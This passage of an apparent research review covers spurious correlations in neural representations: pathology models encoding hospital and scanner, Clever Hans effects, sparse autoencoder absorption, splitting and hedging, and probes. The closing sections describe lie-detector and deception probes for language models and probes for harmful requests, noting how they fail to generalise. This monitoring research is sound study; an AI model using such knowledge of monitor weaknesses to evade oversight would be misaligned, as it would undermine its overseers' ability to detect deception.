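The images from the five centres formed three clusters, one for each scanner model. Three centres had used the same model, and the other two had each used a different one. So what looks like a "hospital" feature may be mostly a scanner feature. However, those two centres may also have differed in their stains, tissue preparation or patients, and the data can't separate these explanations because each of their scanners was used at only one centre. Some researchers isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same slide on two machines.

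If what a network encodes about a hospital comes from the scanner, replacing the scanner could make the network fail, even with the same patients and stains. If it comes from the patients, some of it may be real biology, and removing it could make diagnoses worse.

### X-rays that match because of their lettering

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found that networks trained without labels also encode correlations that break under distribution shift, even though they have no labels to predict by a shortcut. They examined PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions, and fitted a classifier on its activations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

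To imitate the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues merged two public collections. One came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated COVID-19, so all of its scans were negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, came from many sources and contained every positive scan. In the training data, 62% of the GitHub scans were positive. Merging the collections created a strong correlation between source and diagnosis, although the researchers added no cue to any image.

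Accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier got every NIH scan right. On the GitHub scans, accuracy fell to 75.2%, and the classifier flagged 40% of the negatives as COVID-19. With only 25 of these negatives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even a 20% false positive rate would be a problem for a diagnostic tool, and it could not be detected from the overall accuracy alone.

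To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues looked at which parts of two images made the network represent them as similar. They measured similarity as the dot product of the two lists of activations. Their method, BiLRP, traces each activation $\Phi_k$ back through the layers to the regions of the image that produced it, does the same for the second image $x'$, and combines the two:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\bigl(\Phi_k(x)\bigr)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}\bigl(\Phi_k(x')\bigr)$$

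LRP is the tracing step, and ⊗ pairs every region of one image with every region of the other. The result lists each pair of regions with its share of the similarity. For two pairs of COVID-positive scans, most of the similarity came from lettering on the X-rays. The network correctly matched the scans, but lettering also appears on scans of people without COVID-19. The analysis didn't need the diagnosis or the source of the scans. It does depend on accurate tracing, and the two pairs are only an illustration.

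General-purpose networks gave firmer evidence because the researchers could change the suspected cue. CLIP, on which PubMedCLIP is based, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered crops of the same picture, responded to the people in photographs of fish and hardly at all to the fish. The table gives the percent accuracy of classifiers fitted on each network. In the second column, every truck picture carries the logo. In the fourth, every fish picture contains a person, and the researchers rebalanced the kinds of fish.

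| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Each network's performance dropped most where the analysis had found its weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training objective contributed more to these weaknesses than the data did. Lettering and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. A person in the middle of a photograph is likely to remain after cropping, which helps the other two networks. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the objective because the four networks did not all learn from the same pictures.

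The same study tested a simple factory-inspection detector that compared each product photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of faultless products. The detector missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out jagged edges. It had been relying partly on fine-grained noise left by the cruder method. The detector has no learned features, so a correlation can also enter through the way people prepare the data and the way a system measures distance.

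### Present in the network but not used

All 20 pathology models encoded the hospital, but this does not show that any particular diagnosis depended on it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined two networks that process brain scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. The suspicious feature mattered in one network but mostly did not in the other.

The first network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Sex was correlated with binge drinking at about 0.23. The ICON method divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of concepts, the outcome itself, and an unexplained remainder. By this measure, the share due to sex grew from layer to layer until it exceeded that of any other concept, and drinking explained almost no additional variance.

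When two correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with the stronger contribution, so it could have attributed to sex some variance that was due to drinking. Rane and colleagues therefore retrained the network on a subset in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set could explain some of the drop, but the result makes it doubtful that the original network had found much of a brain signature of binge drinking.

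The second network predicted a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Ordinary probes suggested that it relied heavily on shortcuts. They ranked employment status as the most important concept other than age, followed by sex, with reaction time and household income close behind. ICON instead attributed 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and essentially none to employment, sex or income. Rane and colleagues then tested the network on groups of people in whom a particular concept did not have its usual relationship with age. They could build such groups for six concepts, including sex and income, and the average error changed by no more than 0.07 years in any of them. They could not build one for employment, but a separate statistical test found no significant evidence that the prediction depended on employment after controlling for age and the other concepts.

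In this second case, the correlation was in the tool used to interpret the network. Older people are more often retired, so any activations that encode age will also predict employment. Rane and colleagues found the same problem in a controlled test of a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain artificial microscope mark. They audited it using images in which the mark appeared with melanoma increasingly often. The probe's score for the mark rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total, although the network could not have learned to use the mark. With ICON, the score stayed below 1%.

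ICON tests only the concepts on its list and relies on the network encoding them linearly. In the brain-age network, about 22% of the variance in the prediction remained unexplained, and a shortcut that was not on the list could account for some of it.

### How often it happens

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad survey, describes machine learning models in general as sensitive to spurious correlations, typically with backgrounds, textures and secondary objects. An earlier edition, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), attributes these correlations mostly to how people select data. A dataset may be too small to rule out the simpler of two explanations, contain far more of some groups than others, or show a pattern by chance. The 2024 edition classifies remedies by whether they change the data, the representation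 or the learning procedure.

That edition also lists 21 datasets that researchers use to study the problem. Four are medical, and all four are collections of chest X-rays. The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it only shows where researchers have looked. Studies that find that a model relies on a spurious cue are also easier to publish than studies that look for one and find nothing, which makes the brain-age network an unusual case. Researchers can also test only for cues they can name. According to the survey, one of the X-ray collections contains unlabelled hospital tags, stripes and medical devices, and some cues may be patterns that people cannot see.

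This selection affects the pathology results less, because de Jong and colleagues tested publicly available models, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. It therefore seems safe to say that pathology foundation models generally encode the source of a slide. But a benchmark of image patches doesn't measure how often this changes a diagnosis in a working hospital.

### Larger models and broader data

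There is decent evidence that larger models and training sets improve robustness. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the most robust of the 20, as were models trained on both images and text reports. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), summarising the same work, gives a correlation of 0.692 between a model's robustness and its training set size. If that is a rank correlation, as the symbol ρ suggests, training set size accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking. In de Jong and colleagues' comparison, Virchow2 and UNI2-h both scored higher than their predecessors.

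Phikon-v2 scored lower than the original Phikon, at 0.74 against 0.84. In Filiot and colleagues' measurements, H0-mini, a compact model trained to imitate the much larger H-Optimus-0, scored 0.814 on PathoROB's index, and H-Optimus-0 scored 0.811. A network therefore doesn't need to be as large as H-Optimus-0 to be fairly robust.

Virchow2's representation of the lymph-node images separates tumour from normal tissue first and centres second. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) therefore goes too far, for at least this model, in summarising earlier studies as finding that features encode the centre and scanner more prominently than biology, whatever the scale of the training data. A fairer reading is that scale has made the centre less prominent in the best models' features without removing it from any of them.

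It is also unclear which aspect of scale matters, since larger models tend to be newer and to learn from more hospitals. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that diversity of data matters more than volume, though this finding concerns performance on medical tasks in general. It fits the earlier theoretical result on varied sources. Size by itself might even hurt, since networks with far more parameters than they need may rely more on spurious correlations, according to the 2024 survey. The earlier example of a readout that memorised its one cow on sand shows how that can happen.

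### Whether the remedies hold

The simplest remedies do not change the foundation model. A laboratory can adjust the colours of its images to a common standard, or correct the activations statistically for each centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the two together did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. A laboratory can also refit the last layer on balanced data, but this requires both healthy and diseased tissue from every centre involved.

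Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the foundation model, because otherwise every user has to fix the same flaw for each new task. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ordinary trucks did not fall. They report no such repair for the COVID-19 classifier. For the factory detector, they blurred the images slightly before the comparison, which restored almost all of the lost performance.

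Filiot and colleagues, whose company Waiv develops pathology models, trained ten existing foundation models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The table shows scores from before and after this training. It lists PathoROB's version of the index, for which the best possible score is 1, for the five Dutch centres and as an average over three datasets. It also lists the average score on Patho-Bench, a set of diagnostic and prognostic tasks.

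| Model | Dutch centres | Average index | Patho-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.38 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 → 0.90 | 0.76 → 0.91 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.92 | 54.0 → 55.8 |

None of the five Dutch centres had contributed to the extra training, so for these models the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals. Phikon-v2's clusters had matched the centre before the extra training but matched the cancer afterwards, with a score of 0.67 for cancer and 0.01 for centre. Patho-Bench scores rose by less than two points on average, a more modest gain in usefulness than the headline figure of 43%, which is based on the models' positions in a ranking. Before the extra training, GenBio-PathFM was the most robust of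 the ten models and the second worst on Patho-Bench, so the index is a poor guide to how well a model performs its tasks.

Phikon barely recovered on the Dutch images, and even the successes may be less complete than they look. Clusters and nearest neighbours reflect the directions in which activations vary most, so information about the hospital could survive in directions that vary less. These measures would hardly detect it, but a readout fitted on unbalanced data could still pick it up. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) report fewer signs of dataset-specific information after a similar remedy, a small trainable add-on to a foundation model, but say only that the features "may" be more robust across domains.

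## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known correlations

Clusters and nearest neighbours show what dominates a representation, but they don't pick out single features. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to do that by representing each feature with its own latent. But it learns its dictionary from correlated data, so it may merge two features that the network stores separately. It may also hide entanglement if its latents look separate but changing one changes several concepts in the network's output.

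Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check an autoencoder's latents against. Several groups have therefore tested autoencoders on data whose features and correlations they chose.

### What the training rewards

Let $x$ be the network's activations for one input and $z_d$ the activation of latent $d$. Each latent has a direction $w_d$, which is a column of the matrix $W$, and $b$ is a constant. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, writes the standard training objective as

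$$\min_{W,\,z,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\|Wz+b-x\|^2+2\lambda\sum_d z_d\Bigr],\qquad z_d\ge 0,\quad \|w_d\|=1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activation of the latents multiplied by $\lambda$. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a hard limit and keep only the few largest activations.

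In both versions, the objective has no term for concepts, so training recovers the network's own features only if describing the data with them minimizes that objective. This is often not the case for features that occur together.

### Why "starts with S" falls silent on "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described feature absorption in 2024. For example, a latent seems to respond to words starting with S but does not activate on certain ones, such as "short", that have their own latent.

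Counting active latents shows why. Suppose 100 words start with S, and five of them are "short". The network has one direction for "starts with S" and a perpendicular one for the word "short", and both are active on "short". A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction. An absorbing dictionary has the same first latent, but its second latent points along the sum of the two directions, so it can reconstruct "short" by itself.

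| Words | Number | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words starting with S | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| "short" | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 100 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every word exactly, so training favors the sparser, absorbing one. It also favors the absorbing one if the penalty is on total activation, which is 102.1 for that dictionary and 105 for the other when each feature has strength 1. The network's "starts with S" direction is active on all 100 words, so the gap exists only in the dictionary.

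Feature splitting has the same cause. In Dorrell's example, a small dictionary has a latent for maths, while a larger one has latents for geometry and topology instead. The thousand photographs of cows and camels are a similar example, but with correlated features. With four latents for cow, camel, grass and sand, two are active in each photograph, which makes 2,000 activations in total. With four latents for the combinations, such as "cow on grass", only one is active in each photograph, which makes 1,000.

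The saving would be just as large if cows stood on grass and sand equally often, so splitting doesn't depend on a correlation. But because 475 of the 500 cows here stand on grass, a person who looks at examples of the "cow on grass" latent may well mislabel it "cow".

### Which dictionaries can be optimal

Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the penalised objective. For two latents that are each silent at least some of the time, one of the conditions is fairly simple. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\bar z_2$ the average activation of the second latent. Look only at inputs where the first latent is silent, and compute for each

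$$\frac{z_2-\bar z_2}{\bar z_2}$$

The number $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest of these values.

Suppose the first latent represents "dog" and the second "labrador". "Labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, so the only value is −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, so the two latents point in the same direction and are really one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a more specific one that is active only alongside it. Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the latents mutually exclusive.

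The condition is easier to meet for ordinary correlations. Among the 500 photographs without a cow, 475 have no grass, which gives −1, and 25 have grass, which gives +1. That range covers every possible angle, so separate latents for "cow" and "grass" meet the condition. Without the 25 exceptions, they would fail in the same way as "dog" and "labrador". The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so training may still not find the two features.

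With enough latents, splitting can continue almost indefinitely. If two latents are active on some input, a new latent pointing in that input's direction would reconstruct it with less total activation. In the extreme case, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent.

### Too few latents

Feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described in 2025, happens when the dictionary is too narrow. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent to cover both cows and grass, and the network represents them as orthogonal directions, each with strength 1. A latent that points along the "cow" direction misses the grass in 500 photographs, giving a total squared error of 500. A latent that points halfway between the "cow" and "grass" directions reconstructs the 475 cows on grass exactly. Its squared error is 0.5 for each of the 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, for a total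 of 25.

If the loss gives reconstruction enough weight, training will produce the mixed latent. Its activation is 1.41 for a cow on grass and 0.71 for either a cow without grass or grass without a cow, so it can't be used to tell the two exceptions apart. The same was true of the merged pair in the toy network, but here the network still represents the distinction and only the dictionary has lost it.

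Dorrell reaches a similar result for features that a dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the network stores the two at right angles.

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but makes splitting more likely. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chanin's work found absorption also gets worse with width. So there may be no width that avoids all three problems.

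### A sparsity setting of 1.8 instead of 2.0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them can be active at once. Researchers usually choose L0, the average number of active latents per input, as a compromise between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too low does more harm than most users realise.

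Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five features at right angles to one another in a space of 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so the true L0, the average number active at once, is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The autoencoder recovered all five features when L0 was set to 2. When L0 was set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature, but none of the other three. The researchers started this second run at the correct solution, so training moved the autoencoder away from it.

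At a correlation of −0.4, the four latents contained a negative amount of the shared feature. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation in either direction, and there was none at zero correlation. Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely appear together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could therefore contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

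They also prove that under a tight limit on active latents, mixing features within a latent lowers the error. In their worked example, one feature is active alone in 40% of inputs, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the dictionary misses one of the two features whenever both are active, and the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the first latent partly towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.154.

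That calculation keeps the second latent fixed. If that latent can also move, a dictionary with one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both features has no error. This is the absorbing dictionary from the "short" example, so the same pressure can produce either fault.

A more general version of the proof shows that the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum if some inputs have more active features than the limit allows. This version covers a simplified autoencoder without constant terms, and its formula favours positive mixing whatever the sign of the correlation. In the trained autoencoders, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. Their constant terms, which can account for a feature's average, may explain the difference.

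Dorrell's condition seemed to protect correlated features that sometimes occur alone. But when the hard limit is too low, occurring alone no longer protects them, even if it happens often, as it did in the five-feature experiment.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test with 50 randomly correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. A limit of 5 damaged every latent, while a limit of 18 left many of them correct. When the limit started too low, raising it to 11 later in training didn't fully repair the dictionary, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

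Reconstruction error does not reveal these problems. At a limit of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true one. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, and here they would have rejected the true dictionary on that basis.

### Is the setting too low in practice?

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for indirect signs of it. If many latents take in the same correlated feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of latents. With synthetic features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

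On Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most publicly available autoencoders with a recorded L0 are below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most are too sparse.

That conclusion is plausible, but they tested only a few layers of two small models, and the correct L0 could differ in other models or layers. On one layer of Gemma, the measure hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values, so they recommend it for ruling out bad settings, not for finding the exact one. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU, a popular design, learns a separate threshold for each latent, and in the toy experiments it settled near the true L0 for a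 wide range of penalties.

### Sixteen thousand invented features

Tests with five or fifty features are much simpler than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales the method up to 16,384 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. About 34 features are active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is. Random correlations also link the features.

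They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. They graded each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matched best, using the F1 score. F1 combines how often the feature is present when the latent is active with the fraction of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and a perfect score is 1.

The best autoencoder design scored about 0.88. Ordinary probes fitted on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison is imperfect because the probes had labels and the latents may match a slightly different set of features, but it shows that a linear method could find the information. Every feature in this test is a direction by design, so the autoencoders can't be defended here on the common grounds that a real network may not store its features as directions.

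The winning design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains several nested dictionaries at once, which pushes general concepts into the smallest one. It reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. The matching pursuit design, which chooses its latents one after another, reconstructed them best, but its latents matched the features poorly. As the features overlapped more, it explained more of the variance while its latents got worse.

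Stronger correlations between features also raised the variance explained, in every design except Matryoshka, and slightly lowered F1. Both changes were in the same direction as in the smaller experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the effect was small because overlap and hierarchy masked it. The random correlations were also weak. Under the standard settings, a typical pair has a correlation of around 0.05, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature experiment, so the benchmark provides little evidence about pairs as strongly linked as cows and grass.

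### When a whole family shares one latent

*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean that a parent concept such as fruit absorbs its children, so that apple, banana and pear share a single latent. This is close to the reverse of the "starts with S" problem.

Zhang and colleagues calculate when this pays. Every child's direction consists of a common family direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Giving every child a latent costs $\lambda k$ with no error. Using one family latent costs $\lambda$, but it loses all the individual parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2k$. The shared latent is therefore at least as cheap when

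$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

Whether the family merges depends on how many of its members occur together in the training data. With $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 2 when two children occur together, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. If only one child is ever active at a time, no value is high enough to make the family merge.

On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. This test compared the two losses directly, so it mostly checks the algebra. Trained autoencoders are a better test, and they came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a family latent along with some latents for individual children.

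Zhang and colleagues then studied Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using word families from the WordNet database. They measured how much better the latents' directions matched a parent concept than its children, and tested whether this gap followed the order the theory predicts. In new families, the correlations with the prediction were negative, as expected (−0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11). Families of unrelated words didn't reproduce these correlations.

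They had originally preregistered a different test, which identified the single latent that responded most strongly to each prompt, but its scores depended mainly on family size. They replaced it with the family measure, which they developed on one set of families and fixed before scoring another. That protects against tuning the measure to the final data. But they had chosen a different version for each layer, and the simpler one didn't beat the random families at layer 11. The result is encouraging for the theory, but it is weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test would have been.

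### Generated sentences with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept a language model fixed and changed only the correlations in the text used to train the autoencoder. This experiment most directly separates the autoencoder's effects from the network's, because the network can't be responsible if the latents get worse.

Mueller and colleagues used grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In one positive science sentence, for example, a brilliant scientist celebrates remarkable findings. In the main experiment, they made positive sentiment increasingly common in science sentences. They used activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

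For each concept, they picked the latent whose activation correlated best with the label in the training sentences. They then measured that correlation again in test sentences where the concepts were deliberately unrelated. A low correlation in the test sentences can mean that the latent mixes two concepts, or that the correlated training data led them to pick the wrong latent.

Probes did best by a wide margin. Their performance held roughly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, as did that of SpADE, an autoencoder whose latents respond to distance from a learned point. Sparse shift autoencoders were the most resistant to correlation, holding until it reached 1.0. They learn from the differences between pairs of sentences, so their training data includes the effect of changing one concept without another. They also used the model's last layer while the others used a middle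 one, which makes the comparison less direct.

Most methods, including the supervised ones, lost accuracy when the correlation rose above 0.5. A second experiment, which linked past tense with passive voice, gave broadly similar results, except that the probes' accuracy dropped sharply only from 0.9. In the first experiment, autoencoders trained on large amounts of natural text did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences. In the second, they were much better at recognising the past tense. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a large enough dataset may make specially designed text unnecessary.

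The results at a correlation of 1.0 need careful interpretation because, as Mueller and colleagues note, no method can separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Their appendix describes a milder rule, in which science sentences become more positive while sentiment in the other domains stays evenly mixed. But that rule can't produce a correlation of 1.0. If a quarter of the sentences are about science and a third of the rest are positive, making every science sentence positive gives a correlation of only 0.58.

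To reach a correlation of 0.9 or 1.0, they must have changed the mix in some other way, for instance by leaving out positive sentences from the other domains. The appendix says only that they chose examples to match the desired correlation as closely as possible. The decline between 0.5 and 0.9 is more useful than the failure at 1.0, which was unavoidable if no exceptions to the correlation remained and would then show nothing about a method's quality.

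### About ten latents for one concept

Mueller and colleagues also checked how the concepts were spread over the dictionary. Most latents were informative about only one concept, but every concept was spread over more than one latent. When they fitted probes that could use only a limited number of latents, accuracy levelled off at around ten latents for most designs. It was still rising at 50 for the plain design with a penalty on total activation.

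This is feature splitting, and it occurred with concepts as simple as past tense. When a concept is split, the usual practice of finding the one latent that best matches it will miss some instances of the concept. A low score for the best latent also doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has lost the concept.

### Steering one concept moves others

A latent that detects only one concept might be expected to control only one. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each concept to five times its maximum activation. A probe on the last layer then measured how the model's representation of every concept changed. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in concept $j$ after steering the latent for concept $i$, the latent's selectivity is

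$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|}$$

The sum covers all values of the other three concepts. The sum for steering "science", for instance, includes past tense and positive sentiment but not "news". A score of 1 means the intended change is as large as all the side effects combined. The table gives the average selectivity for two levels of correlation in the autoencoder's training text.

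| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Hard limit on active latents | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

This measure is strict because it adds up seven to nine side effects. At 0.29, the average side effect is a little under half as large as the intended change, which is still a lot for a latent that supposedly represents one thing.

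Selectivity was low even when the training text had almost no correlation, and it was higher at a correlation of 0.9 in four of the six comparisons. So correlations in the autoencoder's training text can't be the main cause of these side effects. The language model may link the concepts in its later layers, perhaps because they often appear together in ordinary writing. Raising a latent to five times its maximum may also produce activations unlike any the model normally processes. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

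When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. This means the latents don't interfere with each other, and each has its own side effects. Choosing latents by their influence on the output instead of by their correlation with the label made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

Some latents scored above 1, much better than average. The revised paper therefore concludes that selective control works for some concepts, a milder claim than the first version's summary that latents were "neither selective nor independent". The test was also narrow, covering only four concepts in generated sentences. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that a latent can appear cleanly separated when detecting a concept but still change several concepts when used for steering.

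### What happens to a latent when the correlation breaks

Splitting, absorption and hedging should lead to different mistakes under correlation shift. This is an inference from the worked examples, not a measured result.

An absorbing latent would miss more cases under distribution shift. In the example with 100 words, the "starts with S" latent activates on 95, but in a text where half the words starting with S are "short", it would activate on only half of them. Its activations would still be correct. A split latent would fail in the same way. A "cow on grass" latent labeled "cow" activates on 95% of the cows in the original photographs and 50% in a balanced set. In both cases, other latents in the dictionary still cover the missing examples, so a person could repair the interpretation by combining several latents.

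Hedging is harder to repair. Suppose someone counts any activation above 0.5 in the mixed latent as a cow. The latent is active on 525 of the original photographs, and 500 of those show cows, so it is right 95% of the time. In the balanced set, it is active on 750 photographs and right only 67% of the time. A higher cut-off would remove the false positives but miss every cow on sand. If no other latent separates the animal from the ground, the dictionary needs retraining, even though the network may be fine.

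Mueller and colleagues measured a decline of this general kind by choosing latents on correlated sentences and scoring them on uncorrelated ones, but they didn't work out how much of it came from each fault. *Sparse but Wrong* measured the mixing itself, not the errors it would cause on data with different correlations.

The closest evidence for a real autoencoder on natural text comes from Dorrell, who took an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small's activations on web pages and checked his condition for about 14 million pairs of latents. No pairs violated it on web pages or English Wikipedia. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, typically because one latent was now active only when the other was.

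A violation means the dictionary is no longer optimal for the new data. It doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong, but one of Dorrell's examples nearly does. In it, a latent that responded to islands and beaches on web pages responded to nested indentation in code.

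## Probes tested on data they were not fitted on

A probe is fitted only to separate the examples at hand. If the examples with and without the property also differ in length, wording or subject, the probe can use those differences too, and testing it on new examples from the same collection won't reveal this. Probes still look more trustworthy than a sparse autoencoder's latents, because researchers choose a probe's label before fitting it but label latents only after training. Probes also recognised the known concepts better than latents did in Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences.

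### Truth and association

Azaria and Mitchell, and separately Burns and colleagues, fitted probes to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both kinds in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, failed on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

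In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed that such failures can occur when a feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. In sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the city and country match when the statement is true, but adding "not" makes the statement false when they match. They measured a similar reversal in Llama-2-70B, where the probability the model gave to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for plain sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

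Suppose the network encodes truth as +1 or −1 and association as +3 or −3. A researcher fits a probe by subtracting the average representation of false statements from that of true ones. Fitting on plain sentences gives weights of 2 for truth and 6 for association. Adding negated sentences to the data makes the association average out to a weight of 0.

| Statement | Truth | Association | Score, fitted on plain sentences | Score, fitted on both |
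|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +3 | +20 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −3 | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +3 | +16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −3 | −16 | +2 |

The first probe classifies every plain sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. Marks and Tegmark therefore expected a probe fitted on both sets to generalise better, although the negated sentences only add the word "not".

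This remedy works only if the network encodes truth separately from association. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned later still. Statements that one number is larger than another and statements that one is smaller had opposite truth directions in the 13B model but shared one in the 70B model. A probe on an early layer may therefore fail because the network has not yet computed anything better than association, which would be a fault in the representation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes this view and suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level.

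The choice of examples matters in either case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. All are linear, and they differ mostly in the data they were fitted on. One fitted on bare factual statements, without chat formatting, could perform poorly on chats.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Developers like probes that detect harmful requests because they take much less compute to run than a second language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted such probes on the last layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They combined one collection of harmless prompts with one of harmful prompts and held back a fifth of the data for testing. The probes' accuracy on that fifth was above 98% for almost every combination.

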